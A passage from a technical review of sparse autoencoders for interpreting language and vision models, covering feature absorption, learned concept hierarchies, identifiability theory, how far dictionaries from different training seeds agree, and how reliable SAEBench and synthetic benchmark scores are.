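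Grouping directions also makes attribution less specific. One SASA group with six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons, for which earlier researchers had found 35 separate latents in a standard SAE. Someone looking for references to time can check one group instead of 35 latents, but to find "Monday" they have to work out which combination of the six numbers represents it, and SASA does not provide interpretable coordinates within a group. If "short" and "starts with S" shared a group, neither would suppress the other, but the group's activity alone would not show which was present.

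### Whether learned hierarchies are meaningful

Low absorption does not establish that a dictionary has found sensible parents and children. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific concepts:

- Each latent represents a concept that people can understand.
- A child is more specific than its parent.
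- Children of the same parent are similar to one another.
- The parent is active whenever the child is.
- The parent is usually at least as strongly active as the child.
- An active parent often has an active child.
- The parent's strength rises with that of its children.

The fifth requirement is the most debatable because it treats a latent's value as the strength of the evidence for a concept. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, so they expect the requirement to hold only on average.

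They tested six designs on image data from CLIP and DINOv2 and on image patches processed by Gemma-4 E2B. The designs included matching pursuit and two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. The version from Bussmann and colleagues has nested widths. The other has nested sparsity levels, so it must reconstruct each input from its 64 strongest latents, its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. H-SAE attaches a small set of child latents to each parent, and EWG-SAE penalizes different groups of latents to different degrees. Tree SAEs and SASA were not among the six.

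Only H-SAE has an explicit hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity, which largely guarantees the fourth requirement. Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents, and these were the results for CLIP:

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or below | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
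| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, but inconsistent strengths and few active children |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 2 | More consistent activity, but children no more specific than parents |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | Best overall, with several levels |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent activity, but children less specific than parents |
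| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No hierarchy |

H-SAE's children fired with their parents by design, but many of them responded to images with nothing obvious in common, so a rule about which latents fire together is not enough. Matching pursuit subtracts each selected latent, which makes similar latents unlikely to fire together. It produced no hierarchy on CLIP and at most a single parent with its children on Gemma-4. The relative results were otherwise similar across the three models, which suggests that they depend more on the SAE than on the model. They have not been tested on text.

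No design met all seven requirements. In every design, many parents became weaker as their children became stronger, even when both were active. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, and it matches the gradual suppression that an L1 penalty favors, although most of these SAEs had no such penalty.

Even the best hierarchy, which came from nested sparsity, had some odd groupings. One latent for birds had sensible children for chickens, roosters and hens, but also one for angels, probably because of their wings. Another parent combined swimming pools with billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use "pool" for both. About 1,700 latents in this dictionary had a sibling that fired on mostly the same images, so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates rather than finer distinctions.

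## When the data determine which concepts a dictionary finds

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well and still attribute them to different concepts. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data within the limit on active latents, apart from changes to the order of the latents and the scale of their directions. An identifiable dictionary may still be wrong. In the "short" example, the sparsity penalty always favors the merged latent, so independent training runs could all produce the same dictionary with absorption.

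### Inputs that separate concepts

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular unit directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and each has strength 1 when present. If they always occur together, the merged direction $m = (w_A + w_B)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs every input as well as the two separate directions do. Now suppose that 1% of inputs contain only A, 1% contain only B, and the rest contain both.

| Dictionary | Error, A alone | Error, B alone | Expected error | Active latents per input |
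|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_A$, $w_B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |
| $m$, $w_A$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| $m$, $w_A$, $w_B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Of all two-latent dictionaries that reconstruct these inputs exactly, the one with $w_A$ and $w_B$ needs the fewest active latents, so the exceptions break the tie, though by a small margin. The merged dictionary's error is 0.25% of the activations' average squared length, and it becomes the better choice if the penalty per active latent exceeds 0.0051. A third latent makes merging attractive again, because the dictionary can then store the exceptions separately and use $m$ for everything else.

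A concept that never occurs alone can still be identified if it occurs with different concepts in different inputs. Suppose some inputs combine "French" with "poetry" and others combine "French" with "law", and the strengths of these concepts vary. The activations for each combination spread over a plane, and the two planes share only one line, the direction for "French".

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn these ideas into a theorem. Two SAEs with low reconstruction error have nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values, up to order and sign, under these conditions:

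- Each input activates at most $k$ latents.
- The directions of latents active on any two inputs do not overlap too much.
- No two latents always occur together, and each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough to fill the space that their directions span.

A common form of the overlap condition requires

$$\|D v\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

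for every list of values $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, where $D$ is the dictionary and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The number is $2k$ because two sets of $k$ active latents can differ in at most $2k$ places. If both reconstruct an activation to within an error of $e$, their values differ by at most $2e/\gamma$. When two directions have a cosine of 0.99, $\gamma$ is at most 0.1, so an error of 0.05 allows a difference of 1, as large as a whole concept in the example above. Nobody can check every combination of latents in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data.

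Two encoders can use the same dictionary and still credit different latents for the same activation. With the three-latent dictionary in the table, one encoder could represent $w_A + w_B$ exactly with the latents for A and B, while another could represent it exactly with $m$ alone. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this ambiguity at any level of reconstruction error.

Squires and Ravikumar give a more general criterion, which combines assumptions about how often concepts occur with assumptions about how they produce activations. The concepts are identifiable if only trivial changes to them, such as reordering, are compatible with both sets of assumptions. "Short" and "starts with S" fail the conditions of Nelson and colleagues because no input contains "short" without "starts with S".

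### Disagreement between training runs

SAEs trained on the same real activations often learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

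They then compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these latents had clear explanations, so a concept audit based on one SAE could miss a concept that another would find.

The overlap fell as width or $k$ increased, rose with longer training, and was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is probably not the main cause, since a larger $k$ reduces absorption but also reduced the overlap between seeds. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. They found no absorption in their SAEs, but note that the usual metric may not work for the part of the model they studied.

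Low agreement does not prove that several dictionaries fit the data equally well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if they share an objective, have enough data, reach the best solution, and have an identifiable dictionary. Disagreement could come from a failure of any of these conditions. They compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. More data did not consistently reduce absorption, so it may make latents more reproducible without making them more accurate.

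In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2 to see which latents fail to reappear across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction matched with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The 75% average is not directly comparable with the 42% reported by Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder directions to match and used a different model and a wider SAE.

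The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. But the directions of the unstable latents spanned similar subspaces in different runs. The researchers conclude that the SAEs often found the same region of activation space and divided it differently. Concepts that rarely occur apart would produce this result, because the data would determine the plane they share but not the separate directions within it.

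By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even unrelated sets of directions would overlap considerably at that size, which weakens the evidence for a shared region. However, the researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data, where SAEs found the subspace of the true features without finding the individual directions.

### Concepts an encoder cannot separate

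Agreement between seeds also gives no information about concepts that an SAE design cannot represent. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue that each design rests on assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and that these assumptions determine which concepts it can detect. They found that SAEs miss concepts when the design doesn't allow for concepts that need different numbers of dimensions, or for pairs of concepts that no flat boundary separates.

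A one-dimensional example illustrates the second problem. Suppose three concepts correspond to values of 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a threshold, so it cannot fire on the middle concept alone. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ and latent biases can have a latent that fires only on the middle concept, because that latent only needs to score higher than the others near 2. Every ReLU SAE would miss the middle concept, whatever its seed, so two designs may each give consistent results across seeds and still disagree with each other.

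### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of the variation between dictionaries. It assumes that a model has $M$ features, with at most $K$ active on any input, and that their directions satisfy the overlap condition above. If every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the paper's first theorem implies that no other dictionary can represent the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least $2K$ active on some inputs.

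Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so the second theorem matters more. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features after the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Wider SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the SAE's $k$ equals the true $K$ and that its loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that every feature occurs without each of the others on some minimum share of its inputs, and that strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1.

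The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery on artificial data, so the bound is probably far too conservative.

Parents and children violate the second theorem's assumptions, because a child never occurs without its parent. A third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child accompanies the parent each time. It guarantees a latent that fires on nearly the same inputs as each member of a sufficiently common family, but it does not guarantee the right directions. With $z_p$ and $z_c$ as the strengths of the parent and child, the same activation can be written as

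$$z_p w_p + z_c w_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,w_p + z_c\,(w_c - \lambda w_p)$$

For any positive $\lambda$, each latent on the right still fires on the same inputs as before.

Absorption corresponds to a negative $\lambda$. If $\delta = -\lambda$, the parent's latent has the value $z_p - \delta z_c$. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the child can be much stronger than the parent. The value would then be negative on some inputs, but the SAE's latents cannot be negative. If "short" and "starts with S" always have equal strength, however, $\delta = 1$ makes the parent's latent exactly zero and causes no error. The theorem therefore excludes perfect absorption only if the child can be much stronger than the parent, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether this happens in real models.

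The other important assumption is that $k = K$. The theory's loss does not reward using fewer than $k$ latents, so an SAE with enough active latents does not lower its loss by merging a parent with its child when their strengths vary.

### Tests at different widths

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produce one vector for each text. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, with widths from 512 to 131,072. The value of $k$ rose with the width, from 32 in the four narrowest SAEs to 128 in the two widest.

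The first test was whether latents persist as dictionaries grow. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every wider SAE, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. These figures fell to 59% and 64% when the SAEs with 4,096 latents used $k = 128$ instead of 32. Common latents were more likely to persist in all but the narrowest SAEs, as the theory predicts.

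A cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose for correlated concepts. An equal mixture of perpendicular parent and child directions has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, so it would count as a match. Comparing when latents fire is a better test here, because a latent that merges the parent with one child does not fire on the parent's other inputs. When a match required a correlation of at least 0.7 between the latents' values, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted.

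SAEs trained on different text datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. The datasets' principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases, so similarities between the datasets probably don't fully explain the agreement between SAEs.

Their results also confirm that wider SAEs vary more between seeds. Between two seeds for Gemini, 92% of directions matched at width 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. This is compatible with the atomic theory if the common features are well determined and mostly the rare ones vary. That would also fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents fire less often.

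The theory's most surprising prediction is that a parent feature can disappear as an SAE gains latents, then return as it gains more. For example, "pet" is the parent of "cat" and "dog" in a dataset where every pet is one or the other. An SAE with one latent for these features learns mostly "pet". With two latents, it can learn "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", leaving no latent that fires for all pets. A third latent should allow all three features to appear separately. This last step assumes that feature strengths vary. If every strength were fixed at 1, the two merged latents would already reconstruct everything, and a third would bring no improvement.

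Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in word prefixes, city locations, and species classification. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold with the best F1 on half the data and tested them on the other half. Average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies. For continents, they used questions such as "what continent is [city] in", because no SAE reliably detected the continent without the question.

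For some letters, the parent's latent got worse before it improved. The table gives the share of words on which Gemini's best latent for "starts with a" fired:

| Width | $k$ | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired in place of the latent for "a" on most words starting with those letters. Each of their decoder directions also contained a substantial part of the direction for "a", as expected from absorption.

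### Whether width restores parents

These results appear to contradict Chanin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues, who found that absorption increases with width. The choice of L0 most likely explains the discrepancy, because the SAEs that recovered the parents also had a larger $k$. When Peng and colleagues retrained narrower SAEs with $k = 128$, the parents no longer disappeared at middle widths. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

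This test supports their explanation for the loss of parents, but it undermines the claim that greater width restores them, because the increase in $k$ may have done so instead. An SAE with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$ would help settle the question, but they did not train one. They also retrained only three of the seven narrower widths, not including 2,048, so the test could have missed a small dip. The widest Gemini SAE trained for twice as many steps as the others, which may also explain its good results.

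Results from language models also suggest that L0 affects absorption, which nearly disappeared at high L0 in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' TopK SAEs. Those SAEs still had low F1 scores because their parent latents were imprecise. In the embedding models, however, the SAEs with the largest $k$ had the best F1 scores, so a high L0 may be less harmful there.

The two groups of studies also measured different things. Peng and colleagues used F1, which can rise because precision improves, even if absorption continues. In the widest SAE, the latent for "a" still missed 5% of words starting with "ab" and 7% of those starting with "ap". Peng and colleagues did not calculate absorption rates, so these misses may or may not be due to absorption.

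The type of model may also matter. A language model's activation for a token reflects the token's context and the model's next prediction, whereas the embedding models received each word by itself and represented it with a single vector. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on language models' internal activations next. Until someone runs that test with L0 held constant, the two sets of results are compatible, because width can increase absorption when L0 is too low, while an SAE with enough latents and a suitable L0 can represent both parent and child.

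### Methods that agree more between seeds

Nelson and colleagues tried to make real SAEs meet the conditions of their theorem. They allowed latents to have negative values, added a penalty on overlap between latents likely to be active together, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. They compared pairs of runs on artificial data with randomly chosen directions. Of the latents active in either run, 11% were active in both for an ordinary TopK SAE, compared with 99.7% for an SAE with all three changes.

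The results on Pythia-160M were much less clear:

| Design | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative values allowed | 0.87 | 63% |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.86 | 53% |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.80 | 38% |

Each SAE could activate 40 latents, so an overlap of 40% means that two TopK runs shared about 23 active latents on a typical input. This is a serious problem for attribution because the runs activated different latents even though their matched directions were fairly similar. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues therefore suspect that training fails to find a consistent solution, even though the encoder can represent one.

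ConSDL, the method in *Beyond SAEs*, computes latents by solving an L1-penalized regression on the dictionary's directions for each activation, rather than by using an encoder. It then refits the selected latents without the L1 penalty. It also penalizes similar directions that are active together. Across two vision models and two language models, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, and the values of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures were 18% and 36% above the average for six SAE designs, but only 2% and 13% above the best design on each measure. ConSDL takes more computation, and the tests used only small models.

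On artificial data, agreement between seeds was a good guide to how well the dictionaries recovered the true features. Across designs and settings, agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for latent values. But the artificial concepts occurred independently, so the result does not extend to concepts that imply or often accompany each other. All the runs might agree on the same latents that merge such concepts.

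ConSDL's latents changed considerably with dictionary width. In a vision model, one latent for golden retrievers in a narrow dictionary corresponded to six latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzles in a dictionary four times as wide. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same broad latent at both widths. In Pythia-160M, ConSDL's latent for plants split similarly, while a ReLU SAE again kept its broad latent. These results are not a fair test of the atomic theory's prediction that common features persist, because ConSDL uses an L1 penalty and the wider dictionary for the vision model also had a higher L0. Still, finding the same latents with every seed does not show that a wider dictionary would contain them too.

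## How well benchmarks measure attribution

The same latent merging two concepts can appear in several training runs, so researchers also need to test dictionaries against concepts they know to be present. The most common tests come from SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. Besides the absorption score, three of its eight scores are relevant to correlated concepts: sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

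The sparse probing score is the accuracy of a $k$-sparse probe, usually with $k = 1$, on latents selected by difference in means. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes, drawn from five datasets.

A low score suggests that no small group of latents tracks the concept. When $k$ is above 1, the score can be high despite absorption. In the earlier example, the parent's latent did not fire on the 20% of the parent's inputs where the child's latent fired. On a balanced test set, the parent's latent alone would classify 90% of inputs correctly, and the two latents together would classify all of them correctly. The score also does not measure the decoder, because the probe uses only the latents' values.

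### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SCR tests whether a dictionary has separate latents for two concepts that always occur together in a classifier's training data. With profession and gender, it works as follows:

1. The experimenter takes short biographies of professors and nurses and builds two datasets. The biased one has only male professors and female nurses, while the balanced one has all four combinations.
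2. A linear classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses on the biased dataset. It picks up gender as well as profession, since either one predicts the label.
3. A second classifier learns to predict gender. The experimenter selects the latents that contribute most to its predictions, 20 of them in the main results.
4. The experimenter sets those latents to zero and measures the first classifier's accuracy on the balanced dataset.

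The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{oracle} - A_{biased}}$$

Here $A_{biased}$ is the first classifier's accuracy on the balanced dataset before the ablation, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. If the ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 78% and the oracle reaches 96%, the score is 0.5. The experimenter adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited activation, so any gender information the dictionary failed to capture remains and can lower the score.

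A small example shows which errors SCR detects. Suppose the biased classifier adds 1 for "professor" and 2 for "male", subtracts 1 for "nurse" and 2 for "female", and answers "professor" if the total is positive. It misclassifies every female professor and male nurse, so its accuracy on balanced data is 50%. In the table, a total of zero counts as half correct.

| Dictionary | Latents set to zero | Accuracy | SCR |
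|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each concept | Male, female | 100% | 1 |
| Same, but one merged latent for male professors | Male, female | 100% | 1 |
| Same, but one merged latent for female professors | Male, female | 75% | 0.5 |
| Either dictionary with one merged latent | Male, female, merged | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Only merged latents, one for each combination | All four | 50% | 0 |

SCR detects the last dictionary's failure to separate gender from profession, but it can miss absorption. In the second row, the merged latent still carries gender information, which supports the right answer for male professors. The score also depends on how many latents the experimenter removes.

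Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero rather than amplify them, because amplifying a few latents can change a model's behavior even if many others also represent the concept. Setting latents to zero removes the concept completely only if the selection includes every latent that represents it. The test measures the effect on a classifier, not on the language model, so a high SCR score does not show that the model uses the gender latents.

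### Comparing damage across classes

TPP does not require correlated labels. The experimenter trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, then removes the latents that contribute most to one class and tests every classifier. Let $A_j$ be the original accuracy of classifier $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy without the latents for class $i$. The score is

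$$\text{TPP} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \underset{i \ne j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If removing a profession's latents lowers the accuracy of its own classifier by 20 percentage points and that of the others by 3 on average, the TPP score is 0.17. Removing a latent shared by attorneys and accountants would hurt both classifiers and lower the score. But each text belongs to exactly one class, so TPP does not test whether a dictionary separates classes that occur together. Neither TPP nor SCR can distinguish a latent for a concept from a latent for a word that always accompanies that concept in the dataset.

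On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR and TPP scores at ordinary values of L0. They had no SCR advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to that model's weaker representation of the labeled concepts. Although the two tests are closely related, TPP scores were better at an L0 above 400 and SCR scores were not.

### Data with known features

The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026) can show whether a latent has the right direction, which labels on real text cannot. For each activation, a program draws slightly correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. More common features have lower thresholds.

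The program then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the 16,384 features. These form 128 trees in which each parent has four children, and no two children of the same parent can be active together. The activation is the usual weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a fixed offset. On average, a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with that of its closest neighbor.

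The benchmark compares a dictionary with the true features in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosines:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big|\cos(d_j, w_{m(j)})\big|$$

where $L$ is the number of latents, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $w_{m(j)}$ is the direction of its paired feature. The other measure is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its direction, averaged over all latents.

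Absorption affects F1 and cosine similarity differently. In the earlier example, the parent's latent has the correct direction but a recall of 80%, so its F1 is 0.89. The child's latent fires on the right inputs, but its cosine with the child's feature is only 0.71. Hedging is harder to detect because a latent tilted 17° toward another feature still has a cosine of 0.96 with its own, and its F1 may be perfect.

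The rise in explained variance and slight fall in F1 under stronger correlations fit hedging, but the evidence is limited. Explained variance did not rise for Matryoshka SAEs, an exception that *SynthSAEBench* attributes to dead latents, and MCC showed no clear trend. The correlations tested were also weak. The published procedure implies that the random numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in the standard dataset. This rises to only about 0.08 at the strongest setting because the procedure scales down larger values. Parent and child features are much more closely linked, so the hierarchy probably affects the SAEs more than these correlations do.

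### Testing the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) examines how much six SAEBench scores vary between repeated runs on the same SAE, whether they improve during training, and whether they agree with the known features of *SynthSAEBench*. The last test used artificial versions of the tasks and 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven values of L0. In the artificial SCR task, for example, the "profession" and "gender" were two features from different trees.

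| Score | Latents used or removed | Average score | Variation between repeats | Rank correlation with MCC | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.70 | Rose |
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.65 | Fell for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | −0.64 | Fell |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | 39% | −0.03 | Rose |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.60 | Fell |

The averages and variation come from five runs on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. With ten latents removed, TPP scores vary so much between runs that single runs can reliably distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by about 0.04, which is more than the average score.

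With ten latents, SCR's correlation with MCC was almost as high as that of sparse probing, but SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 latents, the correlation had already fallen to −0.31. One possible reason is that the test removes a fixed number of latents. If a dictionary has only one latent for gender, removing ten means removing nine unrelated ones, which may damage the evidence for profession.

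The study also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data. This is weaker evidence because each variation had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation among five items can easily vary that much by chance.

TPP with ten latents had no relationship to MCC for features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. The correlation was 0.42 for rarer features that the SAEs were not expected to learn. Those features served as a control, so a valid score should have shown no correlation there.

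The most reliable score was the version of sparse probing based on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, which varied by about 0.2% between repeats. But sparse probing scores saturate easily, and can be near-perfect even when an SAE's directions are quite inaccurate. On the artificial data, probes with 16 latents detected individual features with more than 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

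Small improvements in SAE design are even harder to detect. The study trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores, counting different settings of the same test separately. The differences between variants clearly exceeded random variation on only seven scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On SCR with ten latents, a different variant scored best for each seed.

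The study recommends against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. The problems with both scores may explain why Chanin and colleagues got conflicting results from them when they changed the weights of Matryoshka levels. These problems also weaken Bussmann and colleagues' case for equal weights, which is based partly on SCR.

Another experiment shuffled the decoder of a public SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but had another latent's decoder direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004. Sparse probing accuracy stayed at 86%, and the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, stayed at 0.79. The most repeatable probing scores therefore cannot detect the part of absorption that appears in the child latent's decoder direction.

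RAVEL, another SAEBench test, is repeatable and sensitive to the decoder. It transfers latent values between entities, for example from Tokyo to Paris, then checks whether the model changes the country it gives for Paris but not the language. Its main score varied by 0.2% between repeats and fell from 0.70 to 0.29 when the decoder was shuffled. But RAVEL needs a working language model, so researchers cannot check it against artificial activations.

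### Comparisons with random baselines

A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a dictionary with random components would achieve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One has fixed random decoder directions, another has fixed random encoder directions, and the third must keep each decoder direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point. Everything else trains normally. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, using the better starting distribution for each fixed version:

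| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Restricted decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The sparse probing results are the most troubling for attribution. The SAE with random decoder directions reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for chance. The SAEs had about 74,000 latents, and in a dictionary that large, some latents will predict a given label by accident. A single latent that predicts a concept well is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated that concept.

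The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, with three seeds for each. The restricted decoder, which came closest overall, is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a great deal about the data.

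There seems to be no published reply, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a related control. It tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, adjusting only the threshold to match the L0 of a trained SAE. The random SAE had a sparse probing accuracy of 74% with five latents (86% for the trained SAE), an SCR score of about zero (0.21 for the trained SAE) and a RAVEL score of 0.29 (0.70 for the trained SAE). These results are compatible with the high scores of the restricted SAEs, because most of the components in those SAEs were still trained.

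Karvonen and colleagues randomized the language model instead. SAEs trained on an untrained Pythia-1B did much worse at sparse probing and SCR than SAEs trained on the trained model, but they had higher TPP scores. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because classifiers on the untrained model were less accurate to begin with.

### What synthetic data can establish

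Artificial data can disprove a general claim about SAEs or their benchmarks. For example, if SCR ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones, a higher SCR score does not always mean a better dictionary. Artificial data also lets researchers change one property at a time. When *SynthSAEBench* reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less accurately. In a language model, researchers could not change the overlap alone or measure recovery directly.

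*SynthSAEBench* presents its data as a lower-bound test, on the grounds that an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This is reasonable but unproven, because the artificial directions are nearly random, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that networks can give related words overlapping directions. The overlap might make some features easier to find and others harder.

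Success on artificial data is even less certain to carry over to real language models. In the simplest dataset from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but it recovered 43% when some features were much rarer than others. Like the other designs, TopK SAEs had no clear advantage over their restricted versions on Gemma-2-2B.

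Rankings can also change with the training settings. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in the original *SynthSAEBench* experiments, which did not include ordinary TopK SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same benchmark with its own settings and a different measure of recovery, and Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs. With $k = 20$, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.64 for TopK.

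The evidence that *SynthSAEBench* is realistic comes partly from its agreement with SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs do well on both benchmarks, and matching pursuit SAEs do badly on both. The reliability study then used *SynthSAEBench* to judge SAEBench scores, so the two benchmarks do not validate each other independently. However, the case against SCR and TPP doesn't rest only on artificial data, because their scores for a real language model's SAEs varied between repeats and declined during training.

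## What happens when labels are correlated and features are steered

*SynthSAEBench* varies the correlations between artificial features. Mueller and colleagues worked with real sentences and language models, and similarly controlled how often two labeled concepts occurred together in the text used to train SAEs and probes. They then steered the latents that best matched each concept to check whether a latent that detects one concept controls only that concept.

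### Sentences with a controlled correlation

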